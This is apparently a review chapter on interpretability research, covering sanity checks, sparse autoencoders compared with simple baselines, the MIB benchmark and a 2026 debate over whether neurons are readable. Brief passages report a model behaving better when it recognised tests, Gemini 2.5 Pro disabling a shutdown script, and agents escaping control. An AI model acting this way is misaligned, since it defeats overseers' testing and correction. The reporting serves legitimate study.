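This is partly right. With exact measurements, the remaining chance variation comes mostly from the choice of prompts, and researchers can easily add more. In the search for sentiment neurons, a neuron unrelated to sentiment needs a correlation of about 0.15 to pass the 1% threshold by luck with 300 sentences, but only about 0.015 with 30,000. The researcher would still get about 100 false hits, but they would be too weak to be of interest. More prompts don't help with the other problems. A random network still carries information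 about the words, and "A alone" still fits as well as "B alone". Exact access also helps by letting researchers force components to chosen values and build random copies for comparison.

Looser rules are easier to justify for exploration. A researcher browsing a model for interesting neurons is looking for hypotheses, and requiring p-values at that stage would prevent a lot of useful exploration. The Grenoble researchers exempt exploratory work from their framework, along with studies of how well people understand explanations. The exemption for exploration works only if somebody later tests the hypothesis on fresh data, as Olah and colleagues did when they rebuilt curve detectors by hand. For example, a feature's description should be tested on passages other than the ones that suggested it.

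Comparing a probe with probes trained on shuffled labels or randomly rotated activations takes little compute, because the model needs no further training. Controls for sparse autoencoders take much more, because testing against 20 random networks would mean training 20 more autoencoders.

### Who runs these checks now

The randomisation test for saliency maps is still used in the field that produced it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with its own saliency maps and follows Adebayo and colleagues' procedure to report how much those maps change as random weights replace the trained ones. Control tasks remain common in NLP. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one by giving every word in a part-of-speech dataset a random tag.

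Both ideas have reached people who study models for safety reasons. Barez and colleagues explain control tasks and selectivity in their 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a title that echoes Adebayo and colleagues' and a subtitle about whether the method beats random baselines. The evidence for adoption comes from individual papers like these, and Lin and Liu's audits suggest that researchers state causal assumptions much less often than they run controls.

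Some researchers now also design the control around the specific shortcut they suspect a probe might use, which answers part of the criticism from 2020. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers patch it in. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state came. One control therefore gives all the states at a given position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Selectivity against the shuffled labels averaged 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, based on scores where guessing gets 0.5, and it was positive for all 50 probes.

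## Sparse autoencoders measured against simple methods

The controls with random networks cast doubt on the scores people use to judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but they didn't settle whether SAEs are useful. In 2025 several groups tested the usefulness of SAEs directly by comparing them with much simpler methods on the same tasks.

The hopes they were testing came largely from Anthropic. In October 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues there trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and found more than 4,000 features, many of which people could describe in a few words, such as "legal language" or "DNA sequences". In May 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers turned it up far beyond its normal range, the chatbot claimed to be the bridge.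 Others responded to deception or dangerous material, so it seemed possible that SAEs could one day expose them in a more dangerous model.

Other companies and many academics then began working on SAEs. Google DeepMind's team did so because SAEs might turn any activation into something people could read, which would make most other interpretability work far easier, according to its December 2025 publication *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nobody knows a real model's true features, so the 2025 studies used tasks that can be scored without knowing them.

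### Steering and detecting concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) at Stanford compared about a dozen methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model towards it. They used the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for those models. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from a language model's descriptions of the SAEs' features, so the test covered only concepts that the SAEs supposedly contained.

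For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 training passages that included it, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary answers for contrast. Some test passages were traps that used a related word in a different sense. A detection score of 1 is perfect, and guessing gives 0.5.

For steering, the researchers added a concept's direction to the activations while the model answered an everyday request. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for doing what the user asked and for fluency, and the three marks combined as

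overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the question therefore scores zero. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that did best on half of the requests and scored it on the other half.

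| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from the same researchers | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best fits the training passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
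| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Subtracting one average activation from another beat the SAEs at both detecting concepts and steering the model, and asking the model to mention the concept was the best way to steer it. Prompting has an unfair advantage because companies train these models to follow instructions, but anyone who wants to control a model can use prompting. The linear probe detected concepts very well but steered badly, much as Zou and colleagues had found with their utility direction.

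The two SAE rows suggest that bad descriptions caused much of the SAEs' poor performance in detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and chose whichever feature best fitted the training passages, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They accept that the automatic descriptions, which tend to name particular words and miss more abstract ideas, are partly responsible for the poor results. But a program that only counted words scored 0.914, so the detection test was easy for any method with access to the training passages.

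Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried describing features better by using the tags that people attach to their questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They labelled a feature "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. They kept the best matches from eleven forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several forums, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting.

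This comparison is biased toward the SAEs. The LoRA figure comes from AxBench's concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only popular topics for which they had found a well-matched feature. Prompting also scored higher on their topics than on AxBench's, and LoRA probably would have too. Their result still makes it likely that better descriptions would have narrowed the gap in AxBench. They don't recommend the method for products, because they see steering with features as "controlled damage" to a model. They think it is more useful for research, where it can confirm that a feature does what its label suggests.

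### Probes on 113 tasks

Probes have a more obvious use in safety, because a company could run them on every conversation with little compute. An ordinary probe uses several thousand activations, and if its training examples are few or faulty, it can learn accidental patterns in them. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. Neel Nanda was its senior author, and Max Tegmark was a co-author.

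They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had run on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They recorded the larger Gemma model's activations at the last token of each text. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples and fitted a simple classifier to them. The baselines were five standard kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, trained on the raw activations.

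Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether an imagined practitioner would do better with SAE probes added to a set of other methods. For each task, the practitioner chooses one method using separate validation data, and only that method's result on the test data counts, to avoid rewarding lucky wins.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average as a result. The researchers had expected this, so they moved on to conditions that should favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made "yes" examples as rare as one in twenty, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested probes on data unlike the training data. SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions.

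An interpretable feature may generalise badly. One that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a biology task. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this method on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when they used only the last token. But the ordinary probes were still using only the last token. When the researchers let them use the whole text too, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

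Subhash and Josh, the study's two lead authors, describe this as a pattern in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They repeatedly got a promising result for SAEs, then found a stronger baseline that erased the gain. This discouraged them because they had wanted SAEs to do better. They also compared eight SAE designs from the previous two years and found no significant improvement in probing, although newer designs reconstruct activations better.

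A reader of their post doubted that even a perfect SAE would have passed. The researchers used one layer for every task, and a model may have no single feature at that layer for a concept such as "front-page headline". Unlike a probe limited to a few features, an ordinary probe can still combine hundreds of weak clues. A reply accepted the point about layers but said it would probably make little difference. It also conceded that SAEs might faithfully capture the model's own concepts but miss the ones people care about, which would still make them much less useful in practice.

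### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*, a forum post about a task more relevant to safety. Their team had built the SAEs in AxBench and most of those in the probing study, so it had reason to want them to succeed.

The task was to tell whether a user's request was harmful. The training data mixed harmful and harmless requests. The researchers disguised some of the harmful ones with four jailbreaks and included harmless ones that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test measured whether a probe could detect harm in forms absent from its training data. It had 3,850 examples from other collections of requests and used two new jailbreaks.

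A linear probe on the larger Gemma model's activations scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the new kinds of request. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 SAE features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

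Smith and colleagues also rebuilt the activations from the SAE's features and trained a linear probe on them. This probe scored 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar requests, but 0.048 lower on new ones. The SAE had therefore discarded information that helps a probe generalise.

The team acknowledged that the test was slightly unfair to SAEs. While examining the SAE features that best separated the two classes, the researchers noticed one for question marks and realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training anything, so the linear probe benefited from the discovery of a problem found using SAEs.

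The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority because, across several studies, it had been so hard to find a realistic task on which SAEs beat the alternatives. A single failure would not have persuaded the researchers. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but they did not give up on interpretability or commit to abandoning SAEs.

### How much of the model an SAE preserves

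The information missing from the rebuilt activations bears on an older quarrel among safety researchers about how to grade an SAE. A common test replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and lets the rest of the model run. Researchers then measure the model's loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Many papers converted the result into "loss recovered":

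loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Here L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the SAE's reconstruction, and L_zero is its loss with all of the layer's activations set to zero. Suppose these are 2, 3 and 13. The SAE then recovers 10/11 of the loss, or 91%, even though the rise from 2 to 3 cuts the typical probability of the right token from about 13.5% to 5%. The percentage is high only because zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison.

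Lucius Bushnaq, a safety researcher, objected to this measure in a forum post and proposed comparing the damaged model with one that had received less training. By this comparison, inserting one of the best SAEs usually leaves a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original computing power. The best case Bushnaq knew of was an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4, described in OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). With its reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 performs like a model trained with 10% of the computing power, a figure also given in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025). These figures are for one SAE at one layer, and tracing a circuit through features may require SAEs at many layers.

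Small models show the same contrast. In one early project, inserting an SAE into GPT-2 Small raised its loss from about 3.3 to just under 3.6. Guessing at random among the model's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the SAE recovered 96% of the model's improvement over random guessing. But a forum reader estimated that 0.3 is roughly the difference in loss between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion weights.

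Few people in the discussion defended the percentage as a guide to quality. Conmy, of Google DeepMind, said the team had kept the zero baseline mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and that it was easier to explain than replacing activations with an average. The team published the raw losses so that others could rescale them. Conmy thought the comparison with computing power would be a useful addition but too demanding to use as a replacement, because it requires knowing how well smaller models perform.

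Neither measure can show that the features are real. As Bushnaq pointed out, the original neurons reconstruct the activations perfectly but explain nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test of four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the features.

### A benchmark with authors from both communities

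Each of these studies used its own test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tried to give the field a shared one, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its authors include NLP critics of the mechanistic community, such as Sarah Wiegreffe and Yonatan Belinkov, and people close to that community, such as David Bau and Iván Arcuschin. They describe a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field", and theirs treats finding the causes of a model's behaviour as important.

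The tasks are completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Each prompt is paired with fixed counterpart prompts for activation patching, and the researchers keep some test data private so that nobody can tune a method to it.

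In the circuit track, a method ranks the connections in a network by importance, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. For a circuit C in a network N,

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the difference in logits between two possible answers and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. The benchmark then averages over k, the share of connections in the circuit C_k:

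CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

If every circuit recovers 80% of the network's preference for the right answer, CPR is 0.8 and CMD is 0.2. If every circuit recovers 120%, CPR rises to 1.2 but CMD is still 0.2. CPR is therefore suited to finding the parts that help with a task, and CMD to reproducing the network's behaviour, including its mistakes. Reporting both removes one of the hidden choices that made earlier faithfulness scores hard to compare.

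Patching each connection separately takes one run per connection, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes. The method that did best on average improves this estimate by averaging gradients at several points between two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients that Adebayo and colleagues had tested as a saliency method. That method had a CMD of 0.03 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, where 0 is perfect and random circuits scored 0.75.

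Patching connections one at a time sometimes did worse than the estimate. In Qwen, a smaller modern model, patching scored 0.49 on the same task, against 0.02 for integrated gradients (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and partly because the effects of patching single connections may not predict the effect of patching many together.

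In the other track, on causal variables, a method must find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If researchers replace that 1 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The table gives the score, interchange intervention accuracy, as a percentage averaged over layers. "Neurons" here means single entries in the list of activations.

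| Method | Position of right answer, Gemma | Position of right answer, Llama | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 | 74 | 31 | 54 |
| Neurons | 63 | 69 | 33 | 47 |
| Principal components | 64 | 72 | 32 | 37 |
| SAE features | 54 | 55 | 32 | 38 |

The positions come from the easier science questions. DAS, the method at the centre of the dispute over illusions, did best in three of the four columns, which is unsurprising because it trains its directions on the same kind of swap. Training also chose which neurons, components or features the other three methods swapped, so the comparison between those three is fair. SAE features did no better than untransformed neurons, and clearly worse on the science questions. This result is more damaging than losing to a probe, because SAEs are meant to provide better units than neurons.

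BlackboxNLP, the NLP community's own workshop, then used the benchmark for a competition. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants improved results on the circuit track by combining several methods and filtering out components whose effects were unstable. On the causal variable track, they improved results substantially by replacing linear directions with more flexible, nonlinear transformations. This resembles using larger probes, which NLP researchers had learned to distrust.

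### Starting with the simplest method

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had drawn general advice from its experience with SAEs. The researchers wrote that they had spent much of 2024 improving the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity in SAEs but had learned little about whether SAEs were useful. They recommend choosing a distant goal, such as detecting deception in future models, and then a "proxy task" that can be scored today and whose solution would be real evidence of progress. They advise trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something new only when these fail.

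Their main example comes from Anthropic. In the company's existing pre-release tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

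DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read its reasoning and found confusion in it about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always allowed the shutdown, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

This is close to the demand for baselines that Belinkov and other NLP researchers had already made, and Google DeepMind credits both academics and safety researchers with helping it reach these conclusions. But its rule has a different purpose from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which check claims about what a model has learned. Under DeepMind's rule, a probe that works on new data is a success, whether or not the model itself uses the information. This is a sensible standard for a monitoring tool, but a researcher who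 wants to explain the model still needs the older controls. DeepMind partly allows for this by asking that work aimed at understanding make predictions that could fail, and by strictly requiring baselines only for new methods.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that DeepMind's position and that of Leo Gao, who still wants a complete understanding of networks from the bottom up, both miss something important.

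### Discovering concepts nobody had thought of

Most of the 2025 tests gave every method a concept and asked it to find or use that concept. Defenders of SAEs reply that this isn't the main purpose of SAEs. To train a probe for "harmful intent", someone must first think of the concept and collect examples of it, whereas an SAE produces its list of features without anyone specifying what to look for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but add that a dictionary of labelled concepts takes fewer resources to build and is easy to extend.

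DeepMind accepts much of the defence. In a project its team supervised, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study why models invent facts, and unexpectedly found features that respond to names according to whether the model can recall facts about them. Turning these features up or down could make the model invent an answer about something unfamiliar, or claim ignorance about something it could otherwise recall. The team now regards SAEs as a powerful tool for this kind of discovery, but recommends building a dataset once researchers know what they want to study.

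Simple methods can make discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that seemed to separate human writing from ChatGPT's by responding to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts in their dataset more often ended with a full stop, while the human ones tended to end with a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over millions of tokens of other text and saw that it responded most to punctuation, so they could have reached the same conclusion without an SAE. In Anthropic's auditing game, searching the training data by meaning was a good substitute for SAEs. Another early success used SAE features to remove gender bias from a classifier, but deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too.

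The probing study's best evidence for SAEs comes from a well-known dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many labeled grammatical. Three language models voted on a sample of 1,000 sentences and disagreed with a quarter of the labels. An ordinary probe also found many of the labeling errors, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabeled sentences. The feature had an advantage because the SAE learned it without seeing the labels.

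SAEs may also save time. Subhash and Josh found it much easier to spot problems in a dataset with SAE features, which already have descriptions and example texts on a public website. They also doubted that their method with an ordinary probe would reveal a misleading pattern that was only the second or third strongest in the data. They suggested a benchmark in which people do a lot of interpretability work in a short time, where SAEs might finally outperform simpler methods.

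## The October 2026 essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they believed that single neurons were too muddled to study. Nick Cammarata helped to convince them as a co-author of *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay on circuits. He has since moved from OpenAI to Goodfire, and in October 2026 he publicly changed his mind. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* claims that he and others misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. If he is right, much of the work on sparse autoencoders addressed a problem that neurons mostly don't have. He published the 26,000-word essay on its own website and presents it as informal and as a working hypothesis.

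### Rereading the image model

The classic evidence came from InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah's group studied. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit in which a car detector feeds into a layer of dog neurons. He and Olah found it in 2019 and concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only circuit of this kind that they published, and he knows of none from anyone else.

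InceptionV1's last layer had looked like the worst case, because almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata blames the weak tools of the time and design flaws that made the network's later layers overflow. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with design changes that had since become standard, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the cause of the confusing neurons, the smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. Their neurons became broader instead, with one neuron covering many kinds of car where a larger network had separate neurons for particular cars.

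The experiment with sizes is good evidence because it could have produced the opposite result, but it covers only one family of image classifiers. The result fits what Barez and colleagues wrote a month later. They call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, not an established fact, and think it depends on what a network's design permits. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already listed three explanations other than superposition for a neuron that responds to several things: features may lie at an angle to the neurons, they may not be directions at all, or the network may combine simpler parts without having distinct features.

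Cammarata's own explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated things.

Even if every neuron had one clear job, a network could still use superposition elsewhere. The 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 Small all add their output to a running total of 768 numbers, so their output directions have to overlap. The essay therefore addresses why neurons looked muddled and leaves open how the network stores information between layers.

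### What 90 percent of poles means

In many current language models a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate g and a second sum u, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a function called SiLU:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. So the gate determines whether the neuron fires, and u determines the sign.

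| g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.9 |
| 4 | −2 | −7.9 |
| −4 | 2 | −0.1 |

The MLP multiplies each neuron's activation by a list of numbers w, which is fixed for that neuron, and adds the result to the running total. Strong positive and strong negative activations therefore push the model's output in opposite directions. These two kinds of activation are the neuron's poles, and they can serve different functions.

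From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many also respond to a few related things. About 7% do two related things, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

He contrasts this with two results from 2023. Raters at Anthropic gave the median neuron of a one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in the OpenAI project he started, GPT-4 successfully explained about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons. But the OpenAI project measured how well each explanation matched the neuron's activity, which is a stricter test than judging whether a pole has one main job. The gap therefore reflects both changes in models and tools and a change of standard.

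Counting poles also makes the result look cleaner than counting neurons would. If one pole in ten fails, up to one neuron in five could have a failing pole, and a neuron with one function at each pole still has two functions. A model of this size has over a million neurons, so even 2% of poles is tens of thousands that nobody understands, which will matter to people who worry about rare and dangerous behaviour.

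Cammarata's longest caveat concerns weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic also responds faintly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it still has one job depends on how faint an activation the auditor counts. It also depends on whether the auditor groups related things, such as similar idioms in two languages. For strong activations in the sets he examined closely, he puts the share that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, but these were "relatively small samples". He doesn't think a single score matters much, and kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

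Academic researchers had met the threshold problem before. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes neurons in image networks as weighted sums of concepts, fitted over the whole range of activations. It describes one neuron as 2.45 × crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument plus a smaller term. Earlier labelling methods had called the same neuron "lobster", "hand" and "human hands". An auditor could say the neuron has one job or two, or decide that it detects something lobsters and hands share, as Cammarata does with cats and cars.

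### The companion paper

Goodfire published more detailed evidence on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits each MLP into many small ones, called experts, and uses a router to send each token to a few of them.

For every token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations out of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. From a starting loss of 2, that would lower the typical probability of the right token from about 13.5% to 12.8%. Bushnaq's warning about sparse autoencoders also applies here, since a small rise in loss can be equivalent to losing a good deal of training. But this test, unlike one with an autoencoder, adds no second network, so all the remaining activations are the model's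 own.

Next they traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations by these connections into what they call modes. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that matters far more than the others. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The paper compares neurons with random directions, the kind of control that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for. Because modes are defined by a neuron's connections, texts that look unrelated to a reader can share a mode, so the result does not test the essay's 90% figure.

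Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether it predicted anything:

- Given the description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, compared with random text.
- When the model ran on simulated activations instead of the neuron's real ones, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, for strong activations.
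- Text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy control. A description that mentions Colorado will separate a guide to Denver from a recipe, but passages about Utah would be a harder test, like the trap passages in AxBench. The third result is more convincing, because it would be hard to write such text from a wrong description.

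The paper makes more cautious claims than the essay's title. It reports that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Its descriptions also work best at these extremes. The model can mostly do without a neuron's weak activations, which Cammarata found hardest to classify.

### Tests on other models

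*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on 23 November through Anthropic's fellowship programme, is the closest thing to outside confirmation. Shone and Dunlap studied both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, and that when many neurons together recall a fact, most of them represent something related to it.

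The qualification "at once" matters. One neuron in a Llama model pushes towards the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to do two unrelated jobs if its inputs are grouped by topic, but only one if it is judged by its output. An existing automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. This supports Cammarata's complaint that poor tools made neurons look worse than they are, but it is a different measurement from his and doesn't repeat the audit of poles.

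An anonymous forum post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tried to repeat the sparsity test by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models in a family needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. The post adds that Goodfire left untouched a "shared expert" that handles every token, and that counting it raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. The post is minor evidence because its author is unnamed. It also tests only sparsity and not yet the 90% claim, so its title goes further than its results.

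Work on smaller models suggests the opposite. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had a language model describe 100 random neurons and then use each description to sort new passages. Guessing scores 0.5. Neurons in ordinary transformers scored between 0.565 and 0.667, while neurons in a transformer built to keep most of them inactive scored 0.866. Cammarata could reply that this kind of backward-looking automatic scoring misled people in 2023. But the sparse model's score shows that the method can detect readable neurons when a network has them.

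*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses a stricter test. It derives how selective a neuron would appear by chance and compares each neuron with that baseline, in a model that makes predictions from tables of data. It reports "moderate, statistically significant" selectivity in some neurons, a much smaller claim than Cammarata's. The essay's summary gives its 90% figure without such a baseline. Repeating the essay's audit on an untrained copy of Qwen3-32B would help, because sparse autoencoder features have scored well even on untrained transformers.

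### Who had said it before

The essay's opening summary cites four papers. Cammarata co-wrote three of them, and the fourth is Anthropic's 2023 work on sparse autoencoders. He credits "recursive generalization" to a forgotten subsection of his 2021 paper on image models. The summary does not mention that language researchers had been studying neurons as meaningful units for years.

Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that MLP neurons work like entries in a memory, each with a text pattern that triggers it and words it promotes. Goodfire now describes neurons similarly, as do Shone and Dunlap. *N2G* (2023) automatically converted neurons into graphs of the tokens that activate them. The graphs captured first-layer neurons well but later ones less well, because the later neurons responded to more abstract things in more varied contexts.

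The nearest precedent is *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and the research nonprofit Transluce. The researchers reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoders. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control subject–verb agreement. For questions that require finding a city's state and then the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons that each handled one step, and they could change the answer by steering those neurons. The paper first appeared in November 2025, eleven months before the essay.

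The companion paper gives much fuller credit. Tigges and colleagues cite Geva, the Transluce work and several other studies, and say they are continuing that line of work. So Goodfire's researchers knew the literature, but the viral essay mentioned little of it. The account of InceptionV1 still looks new, but the claim about language models mostly extends other people's findings to larger models, with better descriptions.

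*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), an academic paper published the same month as the essay, supports part of that claim. It examined transcoders, which are second networks trained to imitate an MLP using only a few active features. Many of the features were effectively single neurons, and a model's strongest neuron activations explained most of its computation. But the transcoders also represented many interpretable concepts that the neurons didn't, so neurons may not fully replace them.

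### The reactions

MIT Technology Review reported on 19 October, under the headline "We were looking at it wrong", that one researcher had called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another the most important AI paper of the year. The timing helped the essay get attention, because the industry had spent the summer dealing with AI agents that escaped their makers' control. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* later reported that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore had a commercial interest in the attention, but this doesn't affect whether the neurons are readable.

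*Media Monitor* also summarises three sceptical replies from the article. Christopher Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

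Potts had defended interpretability against its sceptics a year earlier, so he is not an opponent of the field. Nanda's reply fits the pragmatic approach that his team at Google DeepMind had already adopted. Readable neurons would make reverse engineering easier to start, but it might still not be worth the effort.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't contradict each other. A label such as "Titanic" describes roughly when a neuron fires, but not how a million neurons combine to produce an answer, just as a correct label for every transistor in Jonas and Kording's chip would not explain how Donkey Kong works. The academic and safety critics hold similar views on this, and Cammarata partly agrees with them. He told the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

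In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum reply to both Goodfire publications, testingthewaters (2026) praises the research but recalls why safety researchers took up this work. In its 2021 paper on transformers, Anthropic hoped to anticipate problems in models that didn't exist yet. A description of what a neuron does on ordinary text may not cover the unusual situation in which a model misbehaves. The writer also regrets that outsiders can't tell whether the methods work on the companies' unreleased models.

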